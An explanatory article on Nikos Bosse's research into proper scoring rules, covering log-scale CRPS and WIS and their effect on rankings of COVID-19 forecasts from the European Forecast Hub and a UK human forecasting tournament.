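# Nikos Bosse on proper scoring rules and scoring forecasts on transformed scales

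## What do the usual forecast scores measure, and why does the size of the numbers matter?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the later outcome into a single number. Meteorologists devised the first ones for weather forecasts, and economists, epidemiologists and online forecasting platforms now use them too. They matter most for probabilistic forecasts, which give a probability for every possible outcome, unlike point forecasts, which give only one number. You cannot tell from a single outcome whether a forecast of 70% was right, so evaluators average scores over many forecasts. Which forecaster has the best average may depend on the scoring rule the evaluators chose.

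Nikos Bosse studies that choice of formula. He trained as a doctor in Göttingen and wrote his thesis, *Navigating Uncertainty* (Bosse, 2024), at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, on evaluating COVID-19 forecasts. While earning both degrees, he worked on research strategy at Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, now lists him as a research engineer. He made his best-known proposal with Sam Abbott, Anne Cori, Edwin van Leeuwen, Johannes Bracher and Sebastian Funk. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (2023) argues that epidemiologists should transform forecasts and observations, for instance by taking logarithms, before computing the two scores they use most, and should report the results alongside the usual scores.

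### Honest forecasts and yes/no questions

Proper scoring rules ensure that a forecaster can't improve her expected score by reporting something other than what she believes. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) state the condition formally in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Suppose the forecaster believes the distribution Q and reports the distribution P, and let S(P, Q) be the score she expects, with lower scores better. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, so no report has a better expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every dishonest report has a worse expected score.

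The oldest example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for events that either happen or do not. If p is the forecast probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is (p − y)². Take someone who believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If she reports p, her expected score is

0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²,

which is lowest at p = 0.7. Exaggerating to 90% would raise it from 0.21 to 0.25. The square is essential here. Under the plain difference |p − y| her expected score would be 0.7 − 0.4p, and she would do best to claim that rain was certain (0.30, against 0.42 for the honest answer). That rule looks just as natural, and it is improper.

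A perfect forecast has a Brier score of 0, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested AI forecasters on 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179.

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If an event occurs after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98, barely worse than the score of 1 for a forecast of 0%. The log score is 4.6 for the 1% forecast and infinite for the 0% forecast. The log score also penalizes milder overconfidence more than underconfidence of the same size. In *Scoring rules in scoringutils* (Bosse, 2025), a guide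 to the software package he helped to write, Bosse simulated a million events with a true probability of 70% and compared forecasts of 85% and 55%. Both errors worsened the average Brier score by about 0.022. The average log score worsened by 0.072 for the overconfident forecast and by 0.047 for the underconfident one.

A proper score guarantees that nobody can expect to do better than a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Real forecasters do not know them, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. People can therefore reasonably disagree about which proper score to use.

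### Scores for counts of cases and deaths

Epidemiologists mostly forecast counts, such as next week's reported deaths in a country. The log score applies directly to these forecasts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast assigned to the observed count. Statisticians call the score local because it depends on nothing else in the forecast. Bosse illustrates this with two forecasts of the points a team will score in a match. Both give the same probability to 2, which turns out to be the result, but one concentrates the remaining probability near 2 and the other spreads much of it over distant values. Both forecasts receive a log score of 1.05.

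The log score is easily confused with a score on the log scale. The log score takes the logarithm of a *probability*, while a score on the log scale takes the logarithm of the forecast and observed *counts*, usually after adding a small constant to handle zeros, and then applies another score. Bosse and colleagues note that the choice of scale doesn't affect how forecasters compare on the log score. Converting the counts to logarithms multiplies the density at the observed value by the same factor in every forecast, so every forecaster's log score shifts by the same amount.

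The obstacles to using the log score were largely practical. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Forecast Hubs (projects that collect forecasts of the same targets from many teams in one format) asked for quantiles instead of full distributions. The quantile at level 0.9, for example, is the count that the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) explained in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* why the log score fits this format badly. The outermost quantiles in the US hub enclosed 98% of the forecast probability, and an analyst would have to guess the shape of the distribution beyond them. With more than 50 states and territories, even a perfectly calibrated model would miss that range about once a week, and those misses weigh heavily in an average log score. FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control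 and Prevention, had already capped the log score's penalty at 10 because the score was so severe, but the cap made it improper.

The hubs turned to a different family of scores. Its parent is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1(x ≥ y))² dx, with the integral running over all values of x.

Here y is the observed count, F(x) is the forecast probability of a count of x or less, and 1(x ≥ y) equals 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For any threshold x, the squared bracket is the Brier score of F(x) as a forecast for the yes/no question "will the count be x or less?" The integral adds up these Brier scores over every threshold.

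Suppose a forecaster is certain of a single number, ŷ. Then F(x) jumps from 0 to 1 at ŷ, and the bracket differs from zero only between ŷ and y. The integral is the length of that gap, |ŷ − y|, so the CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error. A forecast of 90 cases when 100 occur has a CRPS of 10 cases. Spreading the probability can reduce the score. A forecast that gives 80 and 120 a 50% chance each also scores 10 when 100 occur, although either number alone would have scored 20. Because the CRPS uses the whole distribution, it also gives different scores to the two match forecasts with equal log scores. The one concentrated near the result gets 0.23 and the other 1.53.

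The weighted interval score, or WIS, approximates the CRPS when only quantiles are available. For K quantiles q₁ to q_K at levels τ₁ to τ_K it is

WIS(F, y) = (1/K) × Σ 2 × [1(y ≤ qₖ) − τₖ] × (qₖ − y), summed over k = 1 to K.

Each term in the WIS is the distance between a quantile and the observation, weighted according to which side of the quantile the observation falls on. An observation above the 0.75 quantile gets weight 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 and one below it gets 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, because observations above that quantile should be rarer. The hubs used 23 quantiles, which is enough for the WIS to approximate the CRPS well. When Bracher and colleagues rescored 26 models from the 2016/17 FluSight season, average WIS and average CRPS agreed almost perfectly.

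Part of the appeal of the WIS is that it splits into dispersion, overprediction and underprediction. Dispersion comes from the width of the forecast's intervals. Overprediction is the penalty when the observation lies below them, and underprediction the penalty when it lies above. If a forecast has a median of 100 cases and quantiles of 80 and 130 at levels 0.25 and 0.75, and 150 cases occur, the three terms in the sum are 35, 50 and 30, so the WIS is 115/3, or about 38.3. Of this, 8.3 is dispersion, from the distance between 80 and 130, and 30 is underprediction, while overprediction is zero. A wider forecast would have had more dispersion and less underprediction. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, caution against reading a large underprediction component as proof of systematic bias, since well-calibrated forecasts can also have unequal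 components.

The CRPS family and the log score disagree most when a forecast misses badly. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of, say, the number of hospital beds needed on a given day, when the actual number turns out to be 190. The first has a mean of 60 and a wide spread, and the second has a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The log score is slightly better for the first (9.37 against 9.69), because its longer tail gives 190 a higher probability. The WIS is better for the second (87.8 against 103.9), because its quantiles lie closer to 190. A hospital that planned for the 95% quantile would have prepared 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second, so the WIS ordering is arguably the more useful one here.

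### What happens in an average

A score that generalises the absolute error has the same units as the data, which makes it easy to interpret. For the 2016/17 FluSight season, Bracher and colleagues could report that one model's one-week-ahead forecasts of influenza activity were off by 0.25 percentage points on average and another's by 0.35, after allowing for the uncertainty each model had stated. But the score also grows with the numbers. If everything in the earlier example is multiplied by 100, the forecaster gives an even chance to 8,000 and 12,000 cases, and 10,000 occur. The forecast is exactly as good as before relative to the outcome, but its CRPS rises from 10 to 1,000.

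The size of the numbers can affect how models rank. In a hypothetical example, two models each issue a point forecast for a small country, where 100 cases then occur, and for a large country, where 10,000 occur.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the small country (truth: 100) | 50 | 90 |
| Forecast for the large country (truth: 10,000) | 9,500 | 9,000 |
| Absolute errors | 50 and 500 | 10 and 1,000 |
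| Mean absolute error | 275 | 505 |
| Absolute errors of the natural logarithms | 0.693 and 0.051 | 0.105 and 0.105 |
| Mean absolute error of the logarithms | 0.372 | 0.105 |

On the natural scale (the raw counts), model A scores much better than model B, even though its forecast for the small country was half the true figure. The large country accounts for 500 of model A's 550 cases of total error and 1,000 of model B's 1,010, so the small country barely affects the result. If model A had predicted 600 cases there, six times the true figure, its average error would still have been lower than model B's (500 against 505).

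Taking logarithms reverses the ranking of the two models. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so each error now depends on how far off the forecast was in proportion, regardless of the country's size. Model B was 10% too low in both countries, so its error is 0.105 in each. Model A was 5% too low in the large country and 50% too low in the small one, and the second error now dominates its average. Both calculations are correct, but they reflect different judgments about how much a case in the small country should count when comparing the models.

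Larger numbers also tend to worsen the scores of full distributions, because they usually come with more uncertainty. In the scoringutils paper, Bosse, Gruson and colleagues simulated perfect forecasts, in which the forecast distribution was the one that generated the data. Raising the mean while holding the spread fixed left the average CRPS unchanged, but raising the spread increased it strongly. The average log score also rose with the spread, but more slowly. Outcomes usually vary more in absolute terms where counts are high, so even a perfect forecaster gets a worse CRPS there. Over a whole pandemic, an average CRPS or WIS therefore mostly reflects performance in populous countries and around the peaks of waves.

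Epidemiologists knew this when they adopted the WIS. Bracher and colleagues wrote in 2021 that larger states and weeks of high activity dominate average scores, and they defended this emphasis as meaningful because errors should count more where more people are dying. Bracher was one of six authors who proposed in 2023 that evaluators look at the log scale as well. They did not reject the earlier defence, but added that evaluating forecasts on raw counts gives little weight to other important abilities, such as recognising the start of a wave while the numbers are still small.

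## What does taking logarithms before scoring change, and does the score stay honest?

Suppose for now that all counts are positive. Taking the logarithm of every value in a forecast then loses no information, because the probability that the count is at most x equals the probability that its logarithm is at most log x. For a quantile forecast, an evaluator takes the logarithm of each quantile.

Bosse and colleagues interpret a CRPS or WIS on the log scale as a relative error, as an error in the epidemic's predicted growth rate, and as a score whose typical size is the same for large and small counts. The first two interpretations follow from algebra alone, while the third depends on how the data behave.

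### Relative errors

For a point forecast ŷ and an observation y, the CRPS on the log scale is

|log ŷ − log y| = |log(ŷ/y)|.

Since log a is close to a − 1 when a is close to 1, a nearly correct forecast has a log error of about |ŷ − y|/y, the ordinary percentage error. For bigger misses, the percentage error treats forecasts that are too high and too low differently. A forecast of twice the true count has an error of 100%, a forecast of half the true count has an error of 50%, and no positive forecast that is too low can have an error of 100%. The log error is the same for doubling and halving. It stays closest to the symmetric percentage error, which divides the miss by the average of the forecast and the observation.

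| Forecast | Percentage error | Symmetric percentage error | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% too low | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Half the truth | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Double the truth | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Three times the truth | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Ten times the truth | 9.00 | 1.64 | 2.30 |

If s is the symmetric percentage error, the log error is s + s³/12 plus smaller terms, so the two are nearly equal until a forecast is wrong by a factor of two or three. For larger errors, they diverge because the symmetric error cannot exceed 2, while the log error has no upper limit.

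The same holds for full distributions. When 100 cases occur, a forecast that gives 80 and 120 cases equal probability scores 0.101 on the log scale, and it still scores 0.101 if the forecast and the observed count are both 100 times larger.

### Growth rates

Let y₀ be today's count and r the average daily growth rate over the next t days, so that the count then is y₀ exp(rt). Anyone who forecasts that count implicitly forecasts a growth rate, r̂. The log error is

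|log(y₀ exp(r̂t)) − log(y₀ exp(rt))| = t × |r̂ − r|,

which is the error in the growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast.

Suppose there are 100 cases today and cases grow at a rate of 0.10 a day for 14 days, reaching about 406. A forecaster who assumed a rate of 0.05 predicts 201 cases and misses by 204. Another who assumed 0.15 predicts 817 and misses by 411. Both were wrong about the growth rate by 0.05, but in raw counts the overestimate's error is twice as large. After 28 days it would be four times as large. On the log scale, both forecasts have the same error at 14 days, 14 × 0.05 = 0.7. Scoring raw counts therefore favours models that underestimate growth over those that overestimate it by the same amount.

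Because r is an average, the equation holds for any series of positive counts, including those from a shrinking epidemic, and doesn't require steady exponential growth. It does assume that the forecaster started from the right y₀. Growth rates matter in epidemiology because infections multiply, especially early in an outbreak, so a model of transmission is largely a model of how fast they multiply.

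An evaluator could also divide the forecast and the observation by the last count known when the forecast was made. In the example, the true count is then 4.06 times the starting value, and the forecasts are 2.01 and 8.17 times it. This makes scores for large and small countries roughly comparable, but the overestimate still receives twice the penalty of the underestimate. Bosse and colleagues also suggest dividing each week's value by the previous week's, which would judge the shape of the predicted curve. The Forecast Hubs' format rules this out because separate quantiles for each week do not show what a forecaster expects in the second week if the first week's count is high.

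### Typical scores for large and small counts

A perfect forecaster's expected CRPS is half the average distance between two independent draws from her forecast. For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, this is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ.

Near the mean μ, the logarithm has a slope of 1/μ, so taking logarithms shrinks the spread from σ to about σ/μ. The expected CRPS becomes (σ/μ)/√π. If σ is a fixed proportion of μ, this is the same for every μ, and the logarithm is a variance-stabilising transformation. The square root has a slope of 1/(2√μ) and stabilises the variance when the variance is proportional to the mean. The standard example is the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events occurring at a steady rate and has a variance equal to its mean. These formulas give the following expected scores for perfect forecasts.

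| Spread of outcomes | Mean | Natural scale | Square root | Log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ is 20% of the mean | 100 | 11.3 | 0.56 | 0.113 |
| σ is 20% of the mean | 10,000 | 1,128 | 5.6 | 0.113 |
| Poisson | 100 | 5.6 | 0.28 | 0.056 |
| Poisson | 10,000 | 56 | 0.28 | 0.0056 |

For Poisson counts the logarithm overcorrects, and the perfect forecaster's score is ten times worse in the smaller place. Real epidemics usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, so Bosse and colleagues also simulated a negative binomial distribution with mean μ and variance μ + μ²/10. At a mean of 10 the two variance terms are equal, but at a mean of 1,000 the second is 100 times the first, so the standard deviation is nearly proportional to the mean. The expected score on the log scale was almost constant for large means, as the formula predicts. The approximation works less well when the distribution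 is wide relative to its mean.

If forecasters can predict the growth rate equally well in small and large outbreaks, their uncertainty about the count will be proportional to the count, which is the condition the logarithm requires. Bosse and colleagues used a regression on COVID-19 data to test whether real forecasts meet this condition.

### What the logarithm does to each threshold

The log scale also changes how much each threshold x contributes to the CRPS integral, as a short derivation shows. Write u for a threshold on the log scale:

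CRPS(F_log, log y) = ∫ (F(eᵘ) − 1(eᵘ ≥ y))² du.

Now substitute x = eᵘ, so that du = dx/x:

CRPS(F_log, log y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1(x ≥ y))² × (1/x) dx, over all x > 0.

Taking logarithms before computing the CRPS is equivalent to weighting each threshold x in the ordinary CRPS by 1/x. The thresholds from 100 to 200 together get a weight of log 2, or about 0.69, and so do the thresholds from 10,000 to 20,000. On the natural scale, the second range would get 100 times as much weight as the first.

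Statisticians call this kind of score a threshold-weighted CRPS. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, prove in general that weighting the thresholds by a function w gives the same score as first transforming the forecast and observation by a function whose slope is w. The logarithm has slope 1/x, so it gives more weight to small counts. The square root, with slope 1/(2√x), does this more mildly. Meteorologists mostly use such weights to emphasise extremes such as heavy rainfall instead. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) relies on the same equivalence between weighting and transforming.

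The weights can change which of two forecasts scores better, even for a single observation. In an example they call somewhat constructed, Bosse and colleagues compare a Poisson forecast and a geometric forecast, both with a mean of 10. The geometric forecast is much wider and gives zero a probability of 9%. If the count turns out far above 10, the geometric forecast scores better on the natural scale because it gave high counts more probability. On the log scale it scores worse because it also gave a lot of probability to counts near zero, which are very far from the outcome in relative terms.

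### Which changes keep the score proper

Taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the observation means that the forecaster is scored on her prediction of the logarithm of the count. Her beliefs about the count determine her beliefs about its logarithm, and the CRPS rewards honesty about the logarithm as it would about any other quantity. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) proves more generally that a proper score stays proper under any transformation applied to both forecast and observation, and that a strictly proper score stays strictly proper if the transformation keeps different values different. Replacing all counts below 50 with 50, for example, would leave the CRPS proper but not strictly proper, because forecasters could misreport their beliefs about lower counts without worsening their expected scores.

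Bosse and colleagues add two practical conditions. The transformation may depend only on things known when the forecast is made, such as the population or the latest count, and not on the forecast itself. For the CRPS and WIS, it should also preserve the order of the counts (be strictly monotonic), because otherwise distances between values lose their meaning.

Dividing the forecast and the observation by the count that later occurs breaks the first condition, although it looks like a natural way to obtain a relative error. Suppose a forecaster believes that next week's count will be either 50 or 200, with equal probability. As Waghmare and Ziegel note, the CRPS scales with the units, so dividing both by the observed count y divides the CRPS by y. The same error then adds four times as much to the score when 50 occurs as when 200 occurs. Her honest forecast has an expected score of 0.47,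 but she can improve it to 0.30 by claiming that 50 has a probability of 80%. Allen and colleagues give the general result that when evaluators weight a proper score by a function of the outcome, the best report is the forecaster's true distribution reweighted by that function. The log scale weights every *threshold* x by 1/x regardless of the outcome, so her best report remains 50%.

Bosse and colleagues also warn against dividing the score by a feature of the forecast, such as its mean, though they knew of no theoretical argument on the point. In the same example, if evaluators divide the CRPS by the forecast mean, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.300. A forecaster who exaggerates the count by giving 50 a probability of only 35% has a lower, and therefore better, expected score of 0.277.

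Taking the logarithm of the finished CRPS, rather than computing the CRPS from logarithms, makes the score improper. Bosse and colleagues demonstrate this with outcomes whose logarithms follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. They varied the forecaster's reported standard deviation from 0.1 to 2. The expected CRPS was best at the true value of 1, on both the natural and the log scale, but the expected logarithm of the CRPS was best at 0.9. The logarithm magnifies differences between very small scores, so a forecaster gains more from an occasional near-perfect score than she loses from a somewhat larger miss. With counts, a forecaster who names a single number and hits it exactly has a CRPS of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so any chance of an exact hit outweighs all her other errors.

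Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, state that the only way to change a finished score and keep it strictly proper is to multiply it by a positive constant and add another constant. Some scores are exceptions. For yes/no questions, transforming the Brier score s into −log(1 − √s) gives the log score, which is also strictly proper. But evaluators who want a rule that is safe for any proper score should follow theirs.

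### Zeros and the offset

Many places report no deaths in a given week, and zero has no logarithm. The usual remedy is to add a small offset a to every forecast value and observation and score log(x + a). This transformation is still strictly monotonic, so the score stays proper for any a fixed in advance. Propriety doesn't determine which a to use, though the choice can matter a lot.

If a = 1 is added to both the forecast and the outcome before taking logs, forecasting 3 deaths when none occur gives an error of log(4/1) = 1.39. That is more than the error for forecasting 300 deaths when 100 occur (1.09). With a = 10, the first error falls to log(13/10) = 0.26, and the second barely changes, to 1.04. With a = 0.001, the first error would be 8.0, and trivial misses in tiny places could dominate the average.

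The offset a changes the weight on each threshold x from 1/x to 1/(x + a). As a rule of thumb, Bosse and colleagues suggest that the offset makes little difference when x > 5a and a negligible one when x > 50a. At x = 5a the weight is 83% of what it would be without an offset, and at x = 50a it is 98%. With a = 1, the value they used, counts above 5 therefore behave roughly as they would on a pure log scale. If a is far larger than any count, all thresholds get nearly the same weight, and the evaluation is effectively back on the natural scale.

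Small numbers also cause problems within forecasts. Intervals of 0 to 20 cases and 100 to 120 cases are equally wide in raw counts, but on the log scale with a = 1, their widths are 3.04 and 0.18. A model that includes zero in its intervals can therefore receive a large penalty for dispersion, which is arguably fair if zero was never plausible. Bosse and colleagues suggest a larger offset, such as 10, for evaluators who find the penalty excessive, and recommend plotting how much weight each place receives under several offsets before choosing one.

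### Alternatives that do not need a transformation

Evaluators who use the log score do not need to choose a scale, because taking logarithms of the counts lowers every forecaster's score by the same amount, log y, where y is the observed count. Two forecasters with densities of 0.01 and 0.02 at an observed count of 100 have log scores of 4.61 and 3.91, a gap of 0.69 before rounding. On the log scale their scores are 0 and −0.69, so the gap is the same. Any other smooth, strictly monotonic transformation also leaves the gap unchanged. If the forecasts assign probabilities to whole numbers instead of densities, the scores themselves do not change.

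*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) treats this as a reason to distrust the CRPS. It gives the example of two wind forecasts, each containing the same information whether it describes wind speed or the power a turbine produces, which is roughly the cube of the speed. Under the CRPS, the preferred forecaster may depend on whether the evaluator scores speed or power, and the paper calls such a score questionable for decision support. This is a reasonable objection if the choice of scale is arbitrary. But a grid operator who loses money in proportion to errors in power has a reason to score power, and the CRPS lets her evaluate forecasts on that scale. Bosse and colleagues take a similar view of counts and their logarithms, so they propose reporting scores for both.

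Another remedy keeps raw counts but adjusts for how uncertain each forecast is. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, propose the scaled CRPS. With the sign turned so that lower is better, it is

SCRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast F and E denotes an average. The first term divides the typical miss by the forecast's own spread. On its own it would reward forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty, and the second term charges them for doing so, which keeps the score proper. Multiplying all the numbers by 100 adds the same 2.3 to every forecaster's score and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Bolin and Wallin call the score locally scale invariant: a small error costs the same wherever it is the same fraction of the true spread.

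They also give a statistical reason for wanting this property. In 500 simulated series with changing volatility, the average CRPS picked out the true model less often than the scaled CRPS or the log score, because a few highly variable observations dominated it. With unlimited data, all three would find the true model. In real counts of pedestrians on 227 street segments in Stockholm, leaving out the roughly 20 busiest segments halved the average CRPS but changed the scaled CRPS much less. Neither exercise tested the CRPS on the log scale, which is also motivated by the problem of large values dominating the average.

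The scaled CRPS and the log scale still measure different things. Suppose one forecast has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, another has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100, and both outcomes lie two standard deviations above the mean. The scaled CRPS rates the two forecasts as equally bad. On the log scale, the first outcome is 0.18 from the mean and the second is 0.02. Bosse and colleagues prefer the log scale partly because a relative error is easier to explain. The log scale also works for point forecasts, for which the scaled CRPS is undefined because they have no spread.

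Bolin and Wallin do not recommend their score for every purpose, and they give a counterexample from epidemiology. If the cases in each county follow a Poisson distribution with a mean proportional to its population, a scale-invariant score removes the weighting by population, so each person in a small county counts for more than each person in a large one. The log scale would give small counties even more weight, because even a perfect forecaster would score worse there.

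## Which models look best when real COVID-19 forecasts are rescored, and which ranking should count?

The choice of scale affects a ranking only if models differ in where they make their mistakes. Bosse and colleagues looked for such differences in forecasts submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub between 8 March 2021 and 5 December 2022. Each forecast gave 23 quantiles for a location's weekly reported cases or deaths, one to four weeks ahead. They compared the seven models that had forecast both cases and deaths, at all four horizons and in 32 locations, on at least 46 dates. They added 1 to all values before taking logarithms, and most of their results are for two-week-ahead forecasts.

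Before rescoring the forecasts, Bosse and his colleagues removed negative counts and observations that the Hub had marked as anomalies, which made up about 13% of the weeks in an average location (12.1 of 92 for cases and 12.4 for deaths). They also removed under 0.2% of each model's forecasts as errors, because these had an outsized influence on the averages. They warn that a regular evaluation should usually keep such forecasts and count them against the model. Removing them may well have made the two scales agree more than they otherwise would, since a forecast that is far too high distorts an average most on the natural scale.

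### Peaks, upswings and changed rankings

The Hub combined the submitted forecasts into an ensemble, which it recommended to users. On the natural scale, the ensemble's scores for Germany largely followed the size of the epidemic. It received a large penalty for predicting further growth around a peak in May 2022, when cases were already falling, and a very small one for missing an upswing in July 2021, when counts were low. On the log scale, the penalty for the missed peak was smaller and the penalty for the missed upswing was larger. Across the dataset, the log scale penalised overprediction and underprediction more equally, with slightly higher penalties for underprediction.

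Bosse and colleagues used relative skill to compare models that had skipped different weeks. For each pair of models, they divided one model's average score by the other's, using only the forecasts that both had made. A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of its ratios, so 1 is average and lower is better. Dividing average scores is, strictly speaking, improper, but Bosse and colleagues describe it as established practice that most evaluators consider unproblematic.

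For a single target, such as deaths in one country in one week, the models usually ranked in much the same order on both scales. The rankings differed noticeably between scales when scores were averaged over many weeks and countries, and they agreed less at longer horizons. The logarithm therefore altered the results mainly by changing how much each week and country counted, as in the earlier example of a small and a large country.

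The Hub ensemble came first on both scales. Among the case forecasts, the largest changes were for a model called ILM-EKF and the Hub's baseline, a simple reference model. ILM-EKF improved on the log scale because that scale penalizes overprediction less. The baseline did worse because it often assigned substantial probability to zero cases. In Germany in July 2021, some of its 50% intervals for cases reached zero, which made them extremely wide on the log scale.

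The offset also affects how much small countries count. With an offset of 0.001, the smallest locations had the most influence on the ensemble's average score. With offsets of ten times the median count (101,630 for cases and 530 for deaths), the locations' weights looked much like those on the natural scale.

### How scores grew with the counts

The logarithm gives large and small targets similar scores if forecast errors grow in proportion to the count. To test this, Bosse and colleagues fitted the equation

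log(WIS) = α + β × log(median forecast),

which makes the WIS on the natural scale proportional to the median forecast raised to the power β. A β of 1 would favour the logarithm and a β of 0.5 the square root. The estimates ranged from 0.83 to 0.89 across cases, deaths and the four horizons, much closer to the logarithm.

They then regressed the transformed scores on the size of the forecast, where a slope of zero would mean that size no longer mattered. After the logarithm, the slopes lay between −0.01 and −0.04, so small targets still received slightly higher scores. After the square root, they lay between 0.05 and 0.30, so large targets did. The slopes are in different units, and the fitted scores for two-week-ahead case forecasts are easier to compare:

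| Median forecast | Natural scale | Square root | Log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 5.9 | 1.5 | 0.59 |
| 100,000 cases | 19,000 | 52 | 0.30 |
| Second score divided by first | 3,200 | 35 | 0.5 |

The logarithm overcorrects slightly, but a twofold difference is small compared with the others. By the same reasoning, raising counts to a power of about 0.12 would equalise these scores better. Bosse and colleagues mention the Box–Cox family of transformations, which includes such powers, as a possible alternative.

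### Human forecasters against the ensemble

Whether people or models did better at forecasting COVID-19 in the UK depended on the scale used for scoring. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) describes a public tournament that ran for 13 weeks from 24 May 2021. Ninety participants, 21 of them self-described experts, forecast weekly cases and deaths. They could forecast the counts directly or forecast the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects), which a simulation model converted into counts. The organisers compared the median of the participants' forecasts with the European Hub's ensemble. The table gives the WIS for two-week-ahead forecasts divided by the ensemble's WIS, so values below 1 mean that the people did better.

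| | Cases, natural | Cases, log | Deaths, natural | Deaths, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human forecasts combined | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Direct forecasts | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Forecasts of the reproduction number | 1.20 | 0.93 | 2.10 | 1.98 |

For cases, all three human forecasts scored worse than the ensemble on the natural scale and better on the log scale. The ensemble tended to predict fewer cases than the people did. This helped it after cases peaked on 17 July, when everyone predicted too many. The natural-scale average depended heavily on those weeks, particularly on the forecasts made on 19 July for 31 July. The log scale gave more weight to June and early July, when forecasters had underestimated the rise and the ensemble's lower predictions scored worse. Four weeks ahead, however, the ensemble beat the human forecasts on both scales.

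Switching scales also reversed the order of experts and non-experts for death forecasts. Relative to the combined human forecast, experts scored 1.03 and non-experts 1.14 on the natural scale, but 1.29 and 1.06 on the log scale. The organisers awarded prizes of £100, £50 and £25 based on log-scale scores and acknowledge that the natural scale would have led to different payouts.

These results don't settle whether people or models forecast better. For cases on the natural scale, the combined human forecast had an average WIS of 40,100 and the ensemble 38,200, but the standard deviation of their scores exceeded 55,000. Each approach came first in about the same number of weeks whichever scale was used. Four of the authors took part, supplying 118 of the 535 human forecasts. The combined human forecast was also one of the inputs to the Hub ensemble, which probably made the two more alike. Still,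 the choice of scale is most likely to change which forecast ranks first when their scores are close.

### Should large outbreaks count for more?

The regression helps an evaluator find a transformation that equalises scores, but it doesn't show whether large and small outbreaks should count equally. Bracher and colleagues argued in 2021 that they should not. In their example, one forecaster predicts 200 deaths when 400 occur, and another predicts 2 when 4 occur. They think the first error deserves a larger penalty, although both forecasts are half the true figure. The absolute errors are 200 and 2, but on the log scale with an offset of 1 they are 0.69 and 0.51, so nearly all of the difference disappears.

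This argument is strong if a ranking should reflect how many people a bad forecast could affect, but weaker if forecasts are valued for early warning. A health authority may gain more from learning that 50 cases will become 500 than from a precise forecast at the peak. Bosse and colleagues made this point in their 2023 reply, and added that log-scale scores may be less sensitive to outliers and better reflect consistent performance across places and times.

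The two positions are compatible. The 2023 paper makes no assumption about what policymakers value, and it suggests that evaluators could add the natural-scale and log-scale scores together with explicit weights. The combined score stays proper as long as the weights are positive and fixed in advance. They would need to be chosen carefully, because a plain sum would depend almost entirely on the natural-scale score. In the UK tournament, the ensemble's average WIS for cases was 38,200 on the natural scale and 0.25 on the log scale.

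Bracher and colleagues also objected that a forecaster who wants to minimise her expected percentage error should report a number that is hard to interpret, rather than the median or mean of her distribution. The log scale avoids this problem because taking logarithms preserves the order of the counts, so the median remains the best point forecast under the absolute error.

In his thesis, Bosse concedes that on the log scale, small targets may dominate the average score in a way users don't want. He calls the European analysis a "small case study" and says it remains to be seen whether researchers and policymakers find log-scale scores more meaningful in practice. He also asks which score would select the forecasts that decision-makers consider most useful, which neither the Hub analysis nor the UK tournament tested.

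### Scoring the decision instead

Evaluators could also score each forecast by how well a particular decision based on it would have turned out. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) do this for an authority that must divide a fixed number of units, such as ventilators, among several places. For each forecast, they find the division that minimises the expected unmet need. This division makes the probability of a shortage as equal as possible across places, since otherwise the authority could reduce the expected unmet need by moving a unit to a place more likely to run short. The allocation score is the total unmet need under this division once the true need is known, minus the part that even perfect foresight could not have avoided, so the best possible score is zero.

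In their example, a forecast predicts an average need of 1 unit in one place and 4 in another, with an exponential distribution for each. If 10 units are available, the best division under the forecast is 2 and 8. The need turns out to be 1 and 10, so 2 units of need go unmet. Perfect foresight would have left 1 unmet, so the allocation score is the difference, 1. If only 5 units are available, the forecast divides them into 1 and 4, which leaves 6 units of need unmet. Perfect foresight would also have left 6 unmet, so the score is 0. The score tends to be most informative when supply is close to total need, because the division matters most then.

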